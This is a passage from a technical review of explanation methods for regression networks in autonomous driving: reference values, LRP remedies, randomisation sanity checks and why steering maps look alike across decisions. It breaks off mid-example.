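| Frame (a, b, c) | Command | Scores against (0, 0, 0) | Scores against the centred frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred (1, 1, 1) | 0.1 | 2, −2, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0 |
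| Weaker right marking (1, 0.8, 1) | 0.5 | 2, −1.6, 0.1 | 0, 0.4, 0 |
| Weaker left marking (0.8, 1, 1) | −0.3 | 1.6, −2, 0.1 | −0.4, 0, 0 |

The command changes from 0.1 to 0.5 between the first two frames, but their absolute maps have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Both markings look bright in each map, so a viewer would have trouble telling which frame produced the stronger turn. Showing the signs would not help much, because the left marking is positive and the right one negative in all three frames. With the centred frame as the baseline, the attribution assigns the whole change of 0.4 to b in the second frame and the whole change of −0.4 to a in the third.

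The example is simpler than a real road, where both markings move in the image when a car drifts sideways. With a = 1.1 and b = 0.9, the command is again 0.5, and each marking gets an attribution of 0.2 with the centred frame as the baseline. The texture still gets nothing, so the map is narrower than the one with the zero baseline, but it has two bright regions instead of one.

Most driving is nearly straight, and the steering command is then a small difference between large contributions to the left and right. Opposing contributions can also cancel in a classifier, but people usually ask about a class that won by a clear margin.

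### Commands close to zero

When the reference output is close to the network's actual output, the difference to be divided among the pixels is small, so noise affects the map more. Suppose a lane line of 100 pixels accounts for the whole difference between the steering command and driving straight, and gradient noise adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.000005 per metre to every pixel's score. In a bend with a radius of 100 metres, the difference is 0.01 per metre, so each pixel of the line scores 0.0001, twenty times the typical error. On an almost straight road with a radius of 10 kilometres, the difference is only 0.0001 per metre, so each pixel of the line scores 0.000001, a fifth of the typical error.

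Among PilotNet's 13,200 pixels, the largest random error would be about 0.00002. If a program rescales each frame by its own maximum, the map for the bend shows a clear line with faint speckles around it, while the map for the straight road shows speckles all over and no visible line.

The noise in the map does not necessarily shrink when the steering command does, because the output can be as sensitive to a pixel when the road is straight as when it bends.

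Expressing scores as percentages of the command creates a similar problem. In the steering example, the left marking would account for 400% of the command of 0.5 and 2,000% of the command of 0.1. The ratio of total absolute attribution to the size of the command is still a useful warning. It is 7.4 in the first case and 41 in the second. A ratio near 1 means nearly all contributions push the same way, while a high ratio means the command is what remains after most of them cancel.

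Besides using a fixed scale for all frames, an engineer can choose in advance the smallest change in curvature to interpret.

### Changing the reference value

With Integrated Gradients or DeepLift, an engineer changes the reference value by choosing another baseline image. The reference value fixes the total of the scores, but many images can give that same value, and the choice among them determines how the method divides the total among the inputs. In the steering example, the inputs (0, 0, 0), (0.95, 1, 1) and (1, 1.05, 1) all give a command of 0. Against these three baselines, the scores for the command of 0.5 are (2, −1.6, 0.1), (0.1, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0).

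Besides averaging over several baselines, Letzgus and colleagues suggest keeping the original baseline and explaining max(0, f(x) − ỹ), where ỹ is the reference value. This gives the scores of 100 and 0 in the auction, but it works only if the reference lies between zero and the output.

LRP has no baseline image to replace. Subtracting ỹ from the bias of the last layer would barely change the map, because LRP leaves biases unexplained. The network itself has to change, and Letzgus and colleagues propose two ways to do this.

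The first is retraining, in which a second network learns to predict f(x) − ỹ using only examples whose outputs lie in a chosen range around the reference. The engineer freezes the last layer's bias because training could otherwise shift only that bias and leave the rest of the network unchanged. The new network may reach the same predictions by different means. If the original steering network had learned to use bent utility poles, the retrained one might not, and its map would not show the fault.

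The second remedy, restructuring, leaves the network's function unchanged. It works on networks that end in a ReLU layer followed by a linear layer. A step called flooding lowers all activations in the ReLU layer by the same amount, stopping each at zero, until their weighted sum equals the reference value. These lowered activations become the reference, and LRP explains only the differences from them. The engineer then replaces each shifted neuron with three ordinary ReLU neurons that have the same combined output, so that LRP can be applied.

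The auction price, written as a network, shows what flooding does:

f = ½ ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ½ ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ½ ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

For bids of 1,100 and 900, the activations are 2,000, 200 and 0. The first neuron, which responds to the sum of the bids, contributes 1,000 to the price, and the second, which responds to their difference, contributes 100. With a reference of 1,000, flooding lowers both active neurons by 100, so each accounts for 50 of the 100 by which the price exceeds the reference. The difference neuron's share rises from 9% to 50%. This is closer to the intuitive answer but doesn't reach it, because the other half still passes through the sum neuron, to which both bidders contribute.

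#### How well the remedies work

Letzgus and colleagues tested both remedies on five datasets with 4 to 13 input variables and no images, using Shapley values as the standard. They compared them with scaling, which multiplies every LRP score by (y − ỹ)/y. Scaling makes the scores sum to y − ỹ but cannot make a map less diffuse, because it doesn't change the relative brightness of the pixels. It would give (1.6, −1.28, 0.08) instead of (0, 0.4, 0) for the steering command of 0.5 and a reference of 0.1.

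On average, retraining had a 17% lower error than scaling, and restructuring had a more than 22% lower error. The reductions ranged across datasets from 3% to 27% for retraining and from 15% to 34% for restructuring. These improvements are useful, but restructuring still had 12% to 61% of the error of random scores with the correct total, depending on the dataset and the reference.

A PilotNet-style network can be restructured if its last hidden layer uses ReLU neurons. Having only 10 neurons in that layer may help, since Letzgus and colleagues found that restructuring helped more with 20 neurons than with 256. A planner would need a separate restructuring for each output.

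Neither remedy changes the most common steering explanation, though, because its reference is a command of zero and f(x) − ỹ is then just f(x). They help with questions such as why the command is 0.012 per metre instead of the 0.010 that the bend requires. To remove contributions that cancel at zero, an engineer needs a baseline frame, which DeepLift and Integrated Gradients accept directly.

#### Faces and molecules

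Letzgus and colleagues restructured a VGG16-based network that predicts a person's age from a photograph. For a 96-year-old, the map gives positive scores to all the facial features when the reference age is 10. When the reference is 80, mainly the area around the eyes keeps positive scores. The map for a baby is also most specific with the nearest reference, 10 years, where the eyes again stand out. With higher reference ages, the baby's hat becomes more important, perhaps because the network treats it as white hair.

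These maps are the clearest published examples of a regression explanation sharpening as the reference approaches the prediction. But they show only three selected people, and the paper doesn't measure how diffuse each map is. Letzgus and colleagues also changed the flooding formula for references above the predicted age, so the reference is not the only difference between the maps in a row.

Their second demonstration uses a network that predicts the energy holding a molecule together. With zero as the reference, most of the relevance went to the atoms, and the types of bond were hard to tell apart. After retraining with the mean energy per atom in simple molecules as the reference, double bonds and an aromatic ring stood out. They then stretched one bond by 0.4 ångström, which changed the energy both networks predicted. The map with the new reference changed visibly at that bond, but the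 zero-reference map hardly changed.

That resembles the complaint that steering maps can look the same even when the command changes. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the network with the sharper map also responded more strongly to the stretching, predicting an energy change of 2.46 electronvolts compared with 1.45 for the other network.

#### Splitting the output into ranges

*XpertAI* (Letzgus, Müller and Montavon, 2024) divides the output range into intervals instead of moving a single reference. It adds a layer of "range experts", each of which reproduces the output within one interval and stays constant outside it. The experts' outputs add up to the original prediction, and a user can ask for an explanation of any one expert or a weighted combination. With Integrated Gradients, an expert's explanation includes only the part of the path on which the prediction lies inside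 its interval. LRP requires a trained substitute for the last layer, and this substitute may again use different features from the original.

In their age example, they averaged LRP maps over people with a predicted age above 77. The standard map was positive around the mouth. The expert for the highest ages gave the mouth a negative score, but much larger contributions from the lower age ranges had hidden it. To check this, they covered the mouths with an average, younger-looking one, and the predicted age often went up. Covering the eyes in the same way lowered it.

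On five datasets, range experts improved scores on a fidelity test by 2.5% to 51% for LRP and by 2% to 11% for Integrated Gradients. The gain for Integrated Gradients was probably smaller because the researchers already used the average input as its baseline instead of zero. A steering network could use separate experts for sharp left turns, gentle left turns and so on, after all commands are shifted to make them positive. The map for a gentle correction to the right would then no longer include everything that keeps the car out of a sharp left turn.

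### Choosing one number from a trajectory

The simplest number to take from a trajectory is a single coordinate. Its map has a unit and a sign, but it doesn't explain the rest of the trajectory.

Summing or averaging the trajectory points covers the whole plan but creates another way for effects to cancel. If a parked van shifts an early point 0.6 metres left and a later one 0.6 metres right, its score for the sum is zero, even though it changes the shape of the path. Adding forward and sideways coordinates together is worse, because a metre of extra progress can then cancel a metre of swerve.

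Adding up the absolute values of separate maps avoids this, but it requires one map per coordinate. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) used this method on a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that behaves chaotically, like the weather. One of the three inputs had by far the largest total in the Integrated Gradients and Shapley maps. This came mostly from its effect on one output, which was visible only in the separate maps. In a planner, a region with a high total might likewise affect only the last second of the path.

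The distance from the original plan is another option, and it seems natural for a question about what the plan depends on. If P(x) is the plan for the images x, and ŷ the plan for the actual images, the squared distance is

D(x) = ‖P(x) − ŷ‖²

The gradient of D is 2Jᵀ(P(x) − ŷ), where J contains the derivative of each plan coordinate with respect to each pixel. For the actual images, P(x) equals ŷ, so the gradient is zero at every pixel and the map is blank. LRP also gives a blank map because it starts from the value of D, which is zero.

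Integrated Gradients still produces a map, because the plan differs from the actual one at earlier points on the path from the baseline x′ to the input. The scores are in square metres and add up to −‖P(x′) − ŷ‖². A region with a negative score brings the plan closer to the actual one, whichever direction the plan moves.

Yang and colleagues use the ordinary distance without gradients. They divide the camera images into small patches of similar pixels and look for a set of patches such that the plan stays close to the original if the planner sees only that set and changes a lot if the set is missing. The second condition matters because a set that meets only the first may be redundant background.

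An analyst who wants to use gradients can measure the distance from a different plan r, such as continuing straight at the current speed. A convenient version is

s(x) = u · (P(x) − r)

where u is the vector of length 1 that points from r to ŷ. This number is the displacement from r in the direction of the actual plan. Its gradient is generally not zero, its unit is the metre, and the scores add up to the full distance between the plans if the baseline images lead to r. The map then answers a specific question, such as why the planner swerved instead of continuing straight.

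Planners that score candidate paths already produce a single number to explain for each path. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) explains the selected path's score using features found inside a planner by a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates hidden activity into simpler parts. The paper notes that other candidate paths may give considerably different attributions. The planner also has separate outputs for the components of its driving score, so an engineer can explain each one, which could separate regions that matter for safety from those that matter for progress.

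### What raises, lowers or maintains a command

Many visualisation tools show only what increases the output, so for a steering command they show only what pushes it to one side. *Visualizing attention on self driving car*, a notebook.community tutorial for a toy car, therefore makes three maps for a frame in which the network predicts −0.93, a left turn. The first map uses positive gradients, the second uses negative gradients, and the third uses 1/|gradient| to show what maintains the command.

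The third map is misleading. In the equation with two lane markings, the gradients are 2, −2 and 0.1, so this formula would give 0.5 to each marking and 10 to the texture. The texture would seem to maintain the command, although the command hardly depends on it.

In the tutorial, the third map highlights objects in the right corner of the room. The writer infers that they make the car turn left and edits the lane marker out of the picture. The network still predicts a left turn (−0.9986), which the writer takes as confirmation. But a network that generally tends to steer left would do the same. Removing the objects would have been a better test. It is safer to say that a region "maintains" a command if removing the region changes the command in either direction.

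Signs also matter when comparing methods. Higgs and colleagues found that maps from plain gradients were almost uncorrelated with those from methods such as gradient times input when the maps kept their signs, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.02, but taking absolute values raised the correlations to as much as 0.35. Two steering maps can therefore look similar only because their signs were removed. Keeping the signs is not enough if the method assigns them wrongly, as some LRP rules do for negative commands.

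### Regression with localised maps

Regression does not always give diffuse maps. Nogueira, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bounding Boxes in Deep Object Detectors Using Post Hoc Methods*, explained the position of the boxes that detectors draw around cars and other objects in street scenes. For the gradient methods, they reduced each box's four coordinates to one number, either the length of its diagonal or the diagonal's slope.

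The table shows how often the brightest pixel of the map was inside the box. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that passes only positive values back through the network. D-RISE covers random parts of the image and records how the detection changes.

| Method | Share of hits |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.76 |
| D-RISE | 0.75 |
| D-RISE, contrast with a shifted box | 0.21 |
| Grad-CAM, diagonal, network trained only to place boxes | 0.44 |
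| Grad-CAM, diagonal, standard network | 0.38 |
| Grad-CAM, slope, same standard network | 0.10 |

The last two rows use the same network and method, so they are direct evidence that the choice of number matters. Training only for regression raised the Grad-CAM score from 0.38 to 0.44, so a regression objective did not make the maps less localised, at least in this case.

However, a hit is weak evidence about the rest of the map. Guided backpropagation has the best score in the table, but Nogueira and colleagues describe its maps as highly dispersed and prefer D-RISE because it highlights whole regions. Contrasting a box with a slightly shifted one did not help D-RISE either. This method subtracts one normalised map from another, which may leave mostly noise when the two are similar, as with commands close to zero.

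Box regression is also an easier case than steering. The correct position of a box depends mainly on one object, and the standard detector in the study selects a region and then refines the box using the features in that region. A steering network can use any part of the image to compute its command.

No explanation method is clearly best on other regression tasks. *Explanation methods for regression tasks*, a bachelor's thesis by Boers, compared three methods on a network that predicts age. For one face, guided backpropagation highlighted the shoulder, and Integrated Gradients highlighted the face and part of the background. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's responses to altered images, highlighted the hair and jawline. Different methods did best on different tests, so switching methods does not reliably give a sharper or better map.

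### When a diffuse map may be correct

Steering may really depend on many features at once. A road has two edges, several markings and often other cars, and each helps show where to drive. Kim and Canny report that their network responded causally to a variety of features that human drivers also use. If a network averages the lane position over ten dashes, each dash should get a tenth of the attribution, and a map with a single bright dash would be wrong.

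According to Tampuu and colleagues, shifting the regions that VisualBackProp highlights changed PilotNet's steering almost as much as shifting the whole image. The rest of the image therefore contributed little, and a map spread evenly over sky, road and buildings would be inaccurate for that network. But the experiment shifted all the highlighted regions together, so it does not show whether the network needed all of them or only one.

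The maps can also misrepresent redundancy. If a network averages ten dashes, removing one changes the result by a tenth of that dash's contribution. If it uses only the clearest dash, removing any of the others changes nothing, and removing the clearest changes little because the network then uses the next clearest. Integrated Gradients may then highlight a single dash even though the network has nine substitutes. A concentrated map therefore does not prove that a network depends on one cue, although Yang and colleagues treat concentration as a possible warning of planning errors.

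An engineer could help separate these causes by mapping the same command first against a black image and then against several straight-road frames, all on one fixed scale. Attribution that disappears with a straight-road frame as the baseline came from what the frames have in common. If all ten dashes stay bright, the network probably uses them all. Scattered speckles that change with the choice of straight-road frame are more likely to be noise. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for a steering network, so it is still unknown how much of the spread in real steering maps comes from the reference value and how much from the driving task.

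## Why maps mark the same road regions for different decisions

Lane edges, the road ahead and the nearest vehicles can stand out on a map whether the car is turning left, turning right or driving straight. This may be because the attribution method leaves out the part of the network that determines the command, because the camera frames are so alike that any two maps resemble each other, or because the network really does use the same regions for different commands. These causes can occur together, and each needs to be checked separately.

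### Maps from networks with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, step by step from the output layer to the input, and compared the map after each step with the original. If a map stays the same when the weights are randomised, it cannot explain the trained network's decisions. The networks they tested ranged from a small one for handwritten digits to Inception V3, which they randomised in 17 steps.

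Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's layers were randomized, but guided backpropagation maps did not. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) reports that a bug exaggerated the guided backpropagation result by keeping the maps identical even when the early layers were random. In the paper's own test, these maps still stayed the same when the last layer was random.

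The result for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depends on whether the scores keep their signs. In one example, a bird's outline stayed visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps from before and after randomization by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation stayed high for absolute scores, but for signed scores it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

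The learned weights affect whether a pixel pushes the steering command left or right much more than they affect which regions are bright on the heatmap. Unsigned heatmaps show only the bright regions, not the direction. With a black baseline, white lane paint stands out from dark asphalt on these maps even if the gradient is pure noise.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks could not have learned what distinguishes a zero from other digits. Their Integrated Gradients maps still showed the shape of the digit, and an analyst could have mistaken the maps for genuine explanations.

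Adebayo and colleagues also found that some maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. They explain this with a tiny network that slides one 3 by 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. A pixel's gradient then depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it are active. On an even surface such as asphalt, all pixels have the same pattern of active positions and so the same gradient. At an edge such as a lane line or a kerb, the pattern changes, so the edge appears on the map whatever the filter has learned.

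### Why guided backpropagation reproduces edges

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explain guided backpropagation in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, starting with a network of random filters. About half of the filters respond to any given patch of the image. These are the filters whose weights point roughly in the same direction as the patch's pixel values. Their average resembles the patch because everything else in them cancels out.

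Guided backpropagation discards negative values during the backward pass, so every filter that responds to an image patch is added with a positive weight. The sum is close to a copy of the patch, and together these copies reproduce the image, whichever output is being explained. The plain gradient keeps the negative values, so the filters cancel and leave noise.

A good copy needs many filters compared with the size of each filter. For colour filters of 3 by 3 pixels, Nie and colleagues calculate that about a thousand are enough for an error below 0.1. PilotNet's first layer has 24 filters, each 5 by 5 pixels, which is too few for their proof to guarantee a clear copy.

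Training changes what the copy contains, because filters in the first layer of a trained network mostly respond to edges, so patches without edges drop out. On a trained VGG16, the guided backpropagation map looked almost the same whether the fully connected layers had trained or random weights. Nie and colleagues also made a barely visible change to a photograph of a panda that caused the network to classify it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed greatly, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed. VisualBackProp masks do not depend on the output, so they cannot reflect such a change in the fully connected layers either.

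### How later layers lose their influence

Sixt and colleagues showed that several LRP rules have a similar weakness, for a different reason. The rule with α = 1 and β = 0 divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons below it in shares that are never negative and add up to one. Consider an invented network with two neurons in each layer. At every layer, the first neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, while the second passes on 40% and 60%. As a matrix, with one column for each upper neuron, the shares are

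Z = [0.7 0.4; 0.3 0.6]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. The table follows one unit of relevance that starts at either neuron at the top.

| Layers passed | Start at neuron 1 | Start at neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

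Multiplying Z repeatedly by itself gives a matrix whose columns both approach (4/7, 3/7). The gap between the two columns shrinks to 30% of its size at each layer, so after five layers they are nearly equal. A matrix whose columns are all multiples of a single vector has rank one, which means it produces the same pattern from any input relevance, and only the pattern's overall size and sign can change.

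The same thing happens in a real network, although the matrix differs at each layer. Each neuron in the first hidden layer spreads its relevance over the pixels in a pattern. A neuron in the second layer gets a weighted average of these patterns, because its shares are non-negative and add up to one. An average lies between the things it averages, so the patterns in the second layer differ less than those in the first. Each later layer averages the patterns from the layer before, so they keep getting more alike up to the output.

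Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of such matrices converges to a rank-one matrix, under conditions that exclude, for example, columns that do not overlap at all. The product converges quickly in fully connected layers, which mix all the patterns, and more slowly in convolutional layers, which mix only neighbouring positions.

Suppose the upper layers assign relevances of (3, −2) to the two neurons for one command and (−2, 3) for another. After five layers, these opposite relevances become (0.58, 0.42) and (0.57, 0.43), which are too similar to show how the upper layers used the lane edges.

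Negative shares prevent this. If the first neuron passes on shares of 2 and −1 and the second passes on −0.5 and 1.5, the gap grows by a factor of 2.5 at every layer. This preserves both the differences between outputs and the noise.

#### The measurements

To measure the effect on 200 images and three classifiers, Sixt and colleagues put random relevance values into a late layer, passed them back and calculated the cosine similarity of the results. All the rules they tested except DeepLift and LRP-0 reached a similarity of at least 0.99, although LRP-αβ with α = 5 and β = 4 converged somewhat less. On the smallest network, with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, the median for α = 1 and β = 0 was above 0.999999.

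They also compared the map for an image's correct class with the map for a random class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch and is 1 when they are identical. SSIM was very close to 1 for the converging rules and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other methods. For one photograph, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. For a trajectory planner, the equivalent would be a map for the sideways position that looks just like the one for the forward position.

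LRP-0 avoids this convergence because it is the same as gradient times input on these networks. Integrated Gradients avoids it because it uses true gradients, in which negative weights keep their sign. DeepLift's rule for weighted sums prevents it by letting positive and negative contributions influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing in an experiment, DeepLift converged too.

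Combining rules solves only part of the problem. With LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers, randomising VGG16 mainly made whole areas of the map brighter or darker and left the fine detail in place. Similarly, using LRP-0 only at a steering network's output layer corrects the sign for left turns, but the rule used in the layers below can still erase the difference in pattern between decisions.

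PilotNet has more layers than the smallest of these classifiers, and three of its hidden layers are fully connected. The α = 1, β = 0 rule therefore probably loses the influence of PilotNet's later layers as well, though nobody appears to have measured this on a steering network. Because the relevance pattern also depends on the activations, frames with different content can still get different maps. But these maps show what the early layers responded to, not how the network turned those responses into a command.

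*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) reaches similar conclusions from weaker assumptions. Its theory also covers guided backpropagation, which does not fit the argument about non-negative matrices.

### How randomisation tests can mislead

A bad result on a randomisation test does not always mean the map is bad. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) found that guided backpropagation and several LRP variants beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients when the researchers blurred the highest-scoring regions and measured the drop in the output. The order was reversed on randomisation tests. Several of the researchers helped develop LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their main argument is easy to check.

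SSIM includes the covariance of two maps, computed patch by patch. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so their SSIM score is also near zero, which counts as an excellent result. A noisy method therefore passes more easily than a clean one, even if its maps contain no information.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map should stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomised. The lower layers do not change, and strong responses there probably still contribute most to the output. Their theorem implies that if one group of neurons responds five times as strongly as another of the same size, and the weights are random, the weaker group has at most about a 6% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one. If lane paint produces strong responses in the lower layers and asphalt weak ones, an accurate map of the randomised network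 should still show the paint.

Skip connections also make maps more similar. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, much of the signal bypassed that layer, so the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones. It was therefore correct that the map hardly changed. PilotNet has no skip connections, but the residual networks and transformers in newer driving systems do.

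Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but cannot rank the methods that pass. This seems right, but it does not weaken the most serious finding, which is that maps for two outputs of the same trained network are nearly identical. Sixt and colleagues did not randomise any weights when they compared those maps, so lower layers that survive randomisation cannot explain the similarity.

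The result can also depend on the measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG16 and compared maps from SplitLRP, a new variant of LRP. The maps hardly changed by rank correlation (about 1.00) or by a comparison of edge directions (about 0.99), but SSIM was only about 0.45 to 0.56, which on its own would suggest a clear change. *Playing the network backward* (2026) no longer reports SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues, and uses the edge comparison and the rank correlation of absolute scores instead. A test on steering should also include signed scores.

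Whether a method passes a sanity check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contain more than one object, with a label that depends on only one of them. Even guided backpropagation passed on these images: its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. When a photograph contains a single object, a method is unlikely to fail in an obvious way, because that object is the only thing to highlight.

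This suggests an experiment in which an engineer trains two driving networks of the same design on the same frames, one to predict the car's position in its lane and the other to predict the distance to the vehicle ahead. If a method highlights the lane edges equally in both, the method is probably at fault.

Despite the criticism, randomisation is still a standard check. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that researchers report at least one such test and avoid basing strong claims about a model's reasoning on a method largely insensitive to the model's weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepLift maps were sensitive to randomising the weights. It also reports that the rank correlation for Integrated Gradients on an Inception network fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomised.

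### Checks on detectors and driving networks

All these results come from classifiers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both kinds of test to three object detectors and explained box coordinates as well as class scores. Box coordinates are regression outputs, which makes them closer to steering than class scores are. EfficientDet-D0 passed more of the checks than SSD or Faster R-CNN. A method that passes on one network may therefore fail on another, so a result from VGG16 does not replace a test on the driving network.

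No complete randomisation test of a steering network appears to have been published. Hwu and colleagues came closest by making LRP maps of random, photograph-trained and driving networks, but they compared these maps with drivers' gaze instead of with each other. The photograph and driving versions differed very little. One would expect this if their LRP rule lost the influence of the output layer, but it could also mean that the two networks used much the same features.

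If a steering network trained on shuffled labels cannot memorise them, it will learn to output roughly the average command for every frame. Its gradients then shrink towards zero, so the rescaled maps being compared show mostly noise. Training on a set of frames small enough to memorise avoids this.

Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati (2025) write in *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* that Grad-CAM sometimes brightens road edges that the driving policy never used. They cite a survey of explainable AI for driving but did no experiment on this. The claim is plausible, but establishing it would require showing that changing the road edges doesn't change the command. They also cite Adebayo and colleagues against saliency maps in general, although Grad-CAM was one of the methods that passed the tests Adebayo and colleagues ran.

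### The average map

Even a perfect attribution method would give similar maps for most frames of a drive, because the camera is fixed to the car and the lane edges usually run towards the same area near the horizon. A single map with two bright lines where the lane edges usually appear would resemble nearly every map in the drive.

Suppose each frame's map is the sum of an average map A and a deviation D that is specific to the frame. If the deviations of two frames are unrelated to each other and to A, and have the same size, the cosine similarity of the two maps is about

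‖A‖² / (‖A‖² + ‖D‖²)

where the double bars stand for the size of a map, the square root of the sum of its squared scores. If A is three times as large as D, the similarity is 0.9, even though the frame-specific parts have nothing in common.

An invented example with four regions shows how much this can hide. The numbers are shares of the absolute attribution.

| Map | Left edge | Right edge | Road near horizon | Everything else |
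|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of other drives | 30% | 30% | 25% | 15% |
| Left turn | 36% | 26% | 24% | 14% |
| Right turn | 25% | 35% | 25% | 15% |

The network's attribution shifts in opposite directions for the left and right turns. The maps have a cosine similarity of 0.96, which makes it seem as if the network does the same thing in both frames, but after subtracting the average from both maps, the similarity is −0.96.

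Any similarity score between two maps should therefore be compared with each map's similarity to the average map. If the two maps are no more similar to each other than each is to the average, their score is not evidence of anything specific to those two frames. The average should come from other drives. If it includes the frames being compared, subtracting it from their maps lowers their similarity, and if it includes only those two frames, the similarity is always exactly −1. The maps also need a common scale, because dividing each map by its own maximum changes how much of the average it contains.

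The same problem affects randomisation tests. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared maps from an image network before and after randomising all its weights, using cosine similarity, rank correlation and the overlap between the brightest 10% of each map. The overlap would be about 0.10 by chance.

| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of brightest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's built-in explanation | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
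| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |

The maps for different decisions have a cosine similarity of 0.963, but they overlap only as much as two unrelated maps would. The built-in explanation produces smooth maps with similar positive values almost everywhere, and any two such maps have a high cosine similarity, so the high score is not clear evidence of failure. Diffuse steering maps would also score high for this reason. The test used only 28 samples, so the disagreement between the measures matters more than the exact values.

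The subtracted average can still be informative, because a network that uses the lane edges in every frame should have bright lane edges in its average map. To find out how much of the average comes from learning, an engineer can compute it again for the same network with random weights. Whatever appears in both averages probably comes from the scene and the method. If the lane edges are much brighter in the trained network's average, that is better evidence that the network uses them.

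The choice of frames also matters, because successive video frames are nearly identical. A fairer comparison would pair frames from the same stretch of road where the network gives different commands, and frames from different roads where it gives the same command. If the maps from the same stretch are more alike, scene layout affects them more than the command does.

### The same pixels for opposite commands

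A classifier has to determine whether a dog is in the picture. A steering network has to determine where the lane edge is, and for this it needs the edge in every frame. Take a simple network that sees one lane line in an image 200 pixels wide and computes

y = 0.0002 × (c − 100)

where c is the column in which the line appears and y is the curvature per metre. A line in column 110 gives a gentle right turn of +0.002, and a line in column 90 gives an equally gentle left turn of −0.002. If the baseline is a black image with an output of zero, all the attribution falls on the line in both cases. An unsigned, rescaled map then shows one bright line, shifted by a tenth of the image's width. The map is correct, but it mostly repeats what anyone can see in the camera image. What turns the line's position into a command is the formula, which the map does not contain.

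Signed scores would distinguish these two commands. But two networks can have identical signed maps and still follow different rules. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of the left and right lane edges, and two networks compute

f = x₁ + x₂ and g = 2x₁x₂

When both edges have a strength of 1, both networks output 2, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives each edge a score of 1 in both networks. If the left edge fades to 0, the first network's output falls to 1 and the second's falls to 0. This difference matters on a badly marked road, but an engineer could not see it in a map of a frame where both edges are clear.

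Other vehicles are ambiguous in the same way. Du and colleagues inferred from bright vehicles in their maps that their network might use the car in front as a guide, but an unsigned gradient map would also be consistent with a network that steers around it. If the car is slightly to the right, following it should push the command to the right and avoiding it should push the command to the left, so the sign would help distinguish the two. The sign would not show whether the network recognised a car, responded to its shadow or used it to find the middle of the lane.

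*Driving the Wrong Way* describes this as a general limit of saliency methods for driving, which show where in the input the model focuses but not what it has learned to represent. The paper adds that several factors usually influence a driving decision, while saliency maps highlight only the most prominent one. If the lane edges are always the most prominent factor, a cyclist who slightly changes the plan may be marked too faintly to see.

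### Influences outside the image

Maps for different decisions can be identical even when the attribution method works correctly. The clearest case is a planner at a junction that gets the same camera frame twice, once with the route command "left" and once with "right". If the network adds the effect of the command to a number it computes from the image, the pixel scores are the same, because the image and its contribution are unchanged. If the command alters how the network processes the image, the pixel scores can differ, but the map still doesn't show the command itself.

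Experiments with one driving system show that such inputs can matter. Patapati and colleagues built a network that outputs steering and speed from a front camera image, an overhead map of the surroundings and the next waypoint on the route, and measured how often several versions of it completed a drive without major infractions.

| Inputs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Camera, map and waypoint | 95% |
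| Camera and map | 90% |
| Camera and waypoint | 88% |
| Camera only | 84% |

An attribution map over the camera's pixels would leave out whatever produced the difference between 84% and 95%. The results table has no version without the camera, so we don't know how well the network would do with only the map and waypoint as inputs.

Past commands are a greater risk because steering changes little from one frame to the next, so a network that receives its previous command can get a low training error by repeating it. When a human driver steers right in two consecutive frames, the bend in the road causes both commands, and the first does not cause the second. Researchers in imitation learning, which trains networks to copy an expert's actions, call this mistake causal confusion. The network relies on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of its cause. Such a network can look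 accurate on recorded drives and then fail to begin a turn when it controls the car.

A pixel map may not reveal the mistake. Take a network that computes

y = 0.95p + 0.05v(x)

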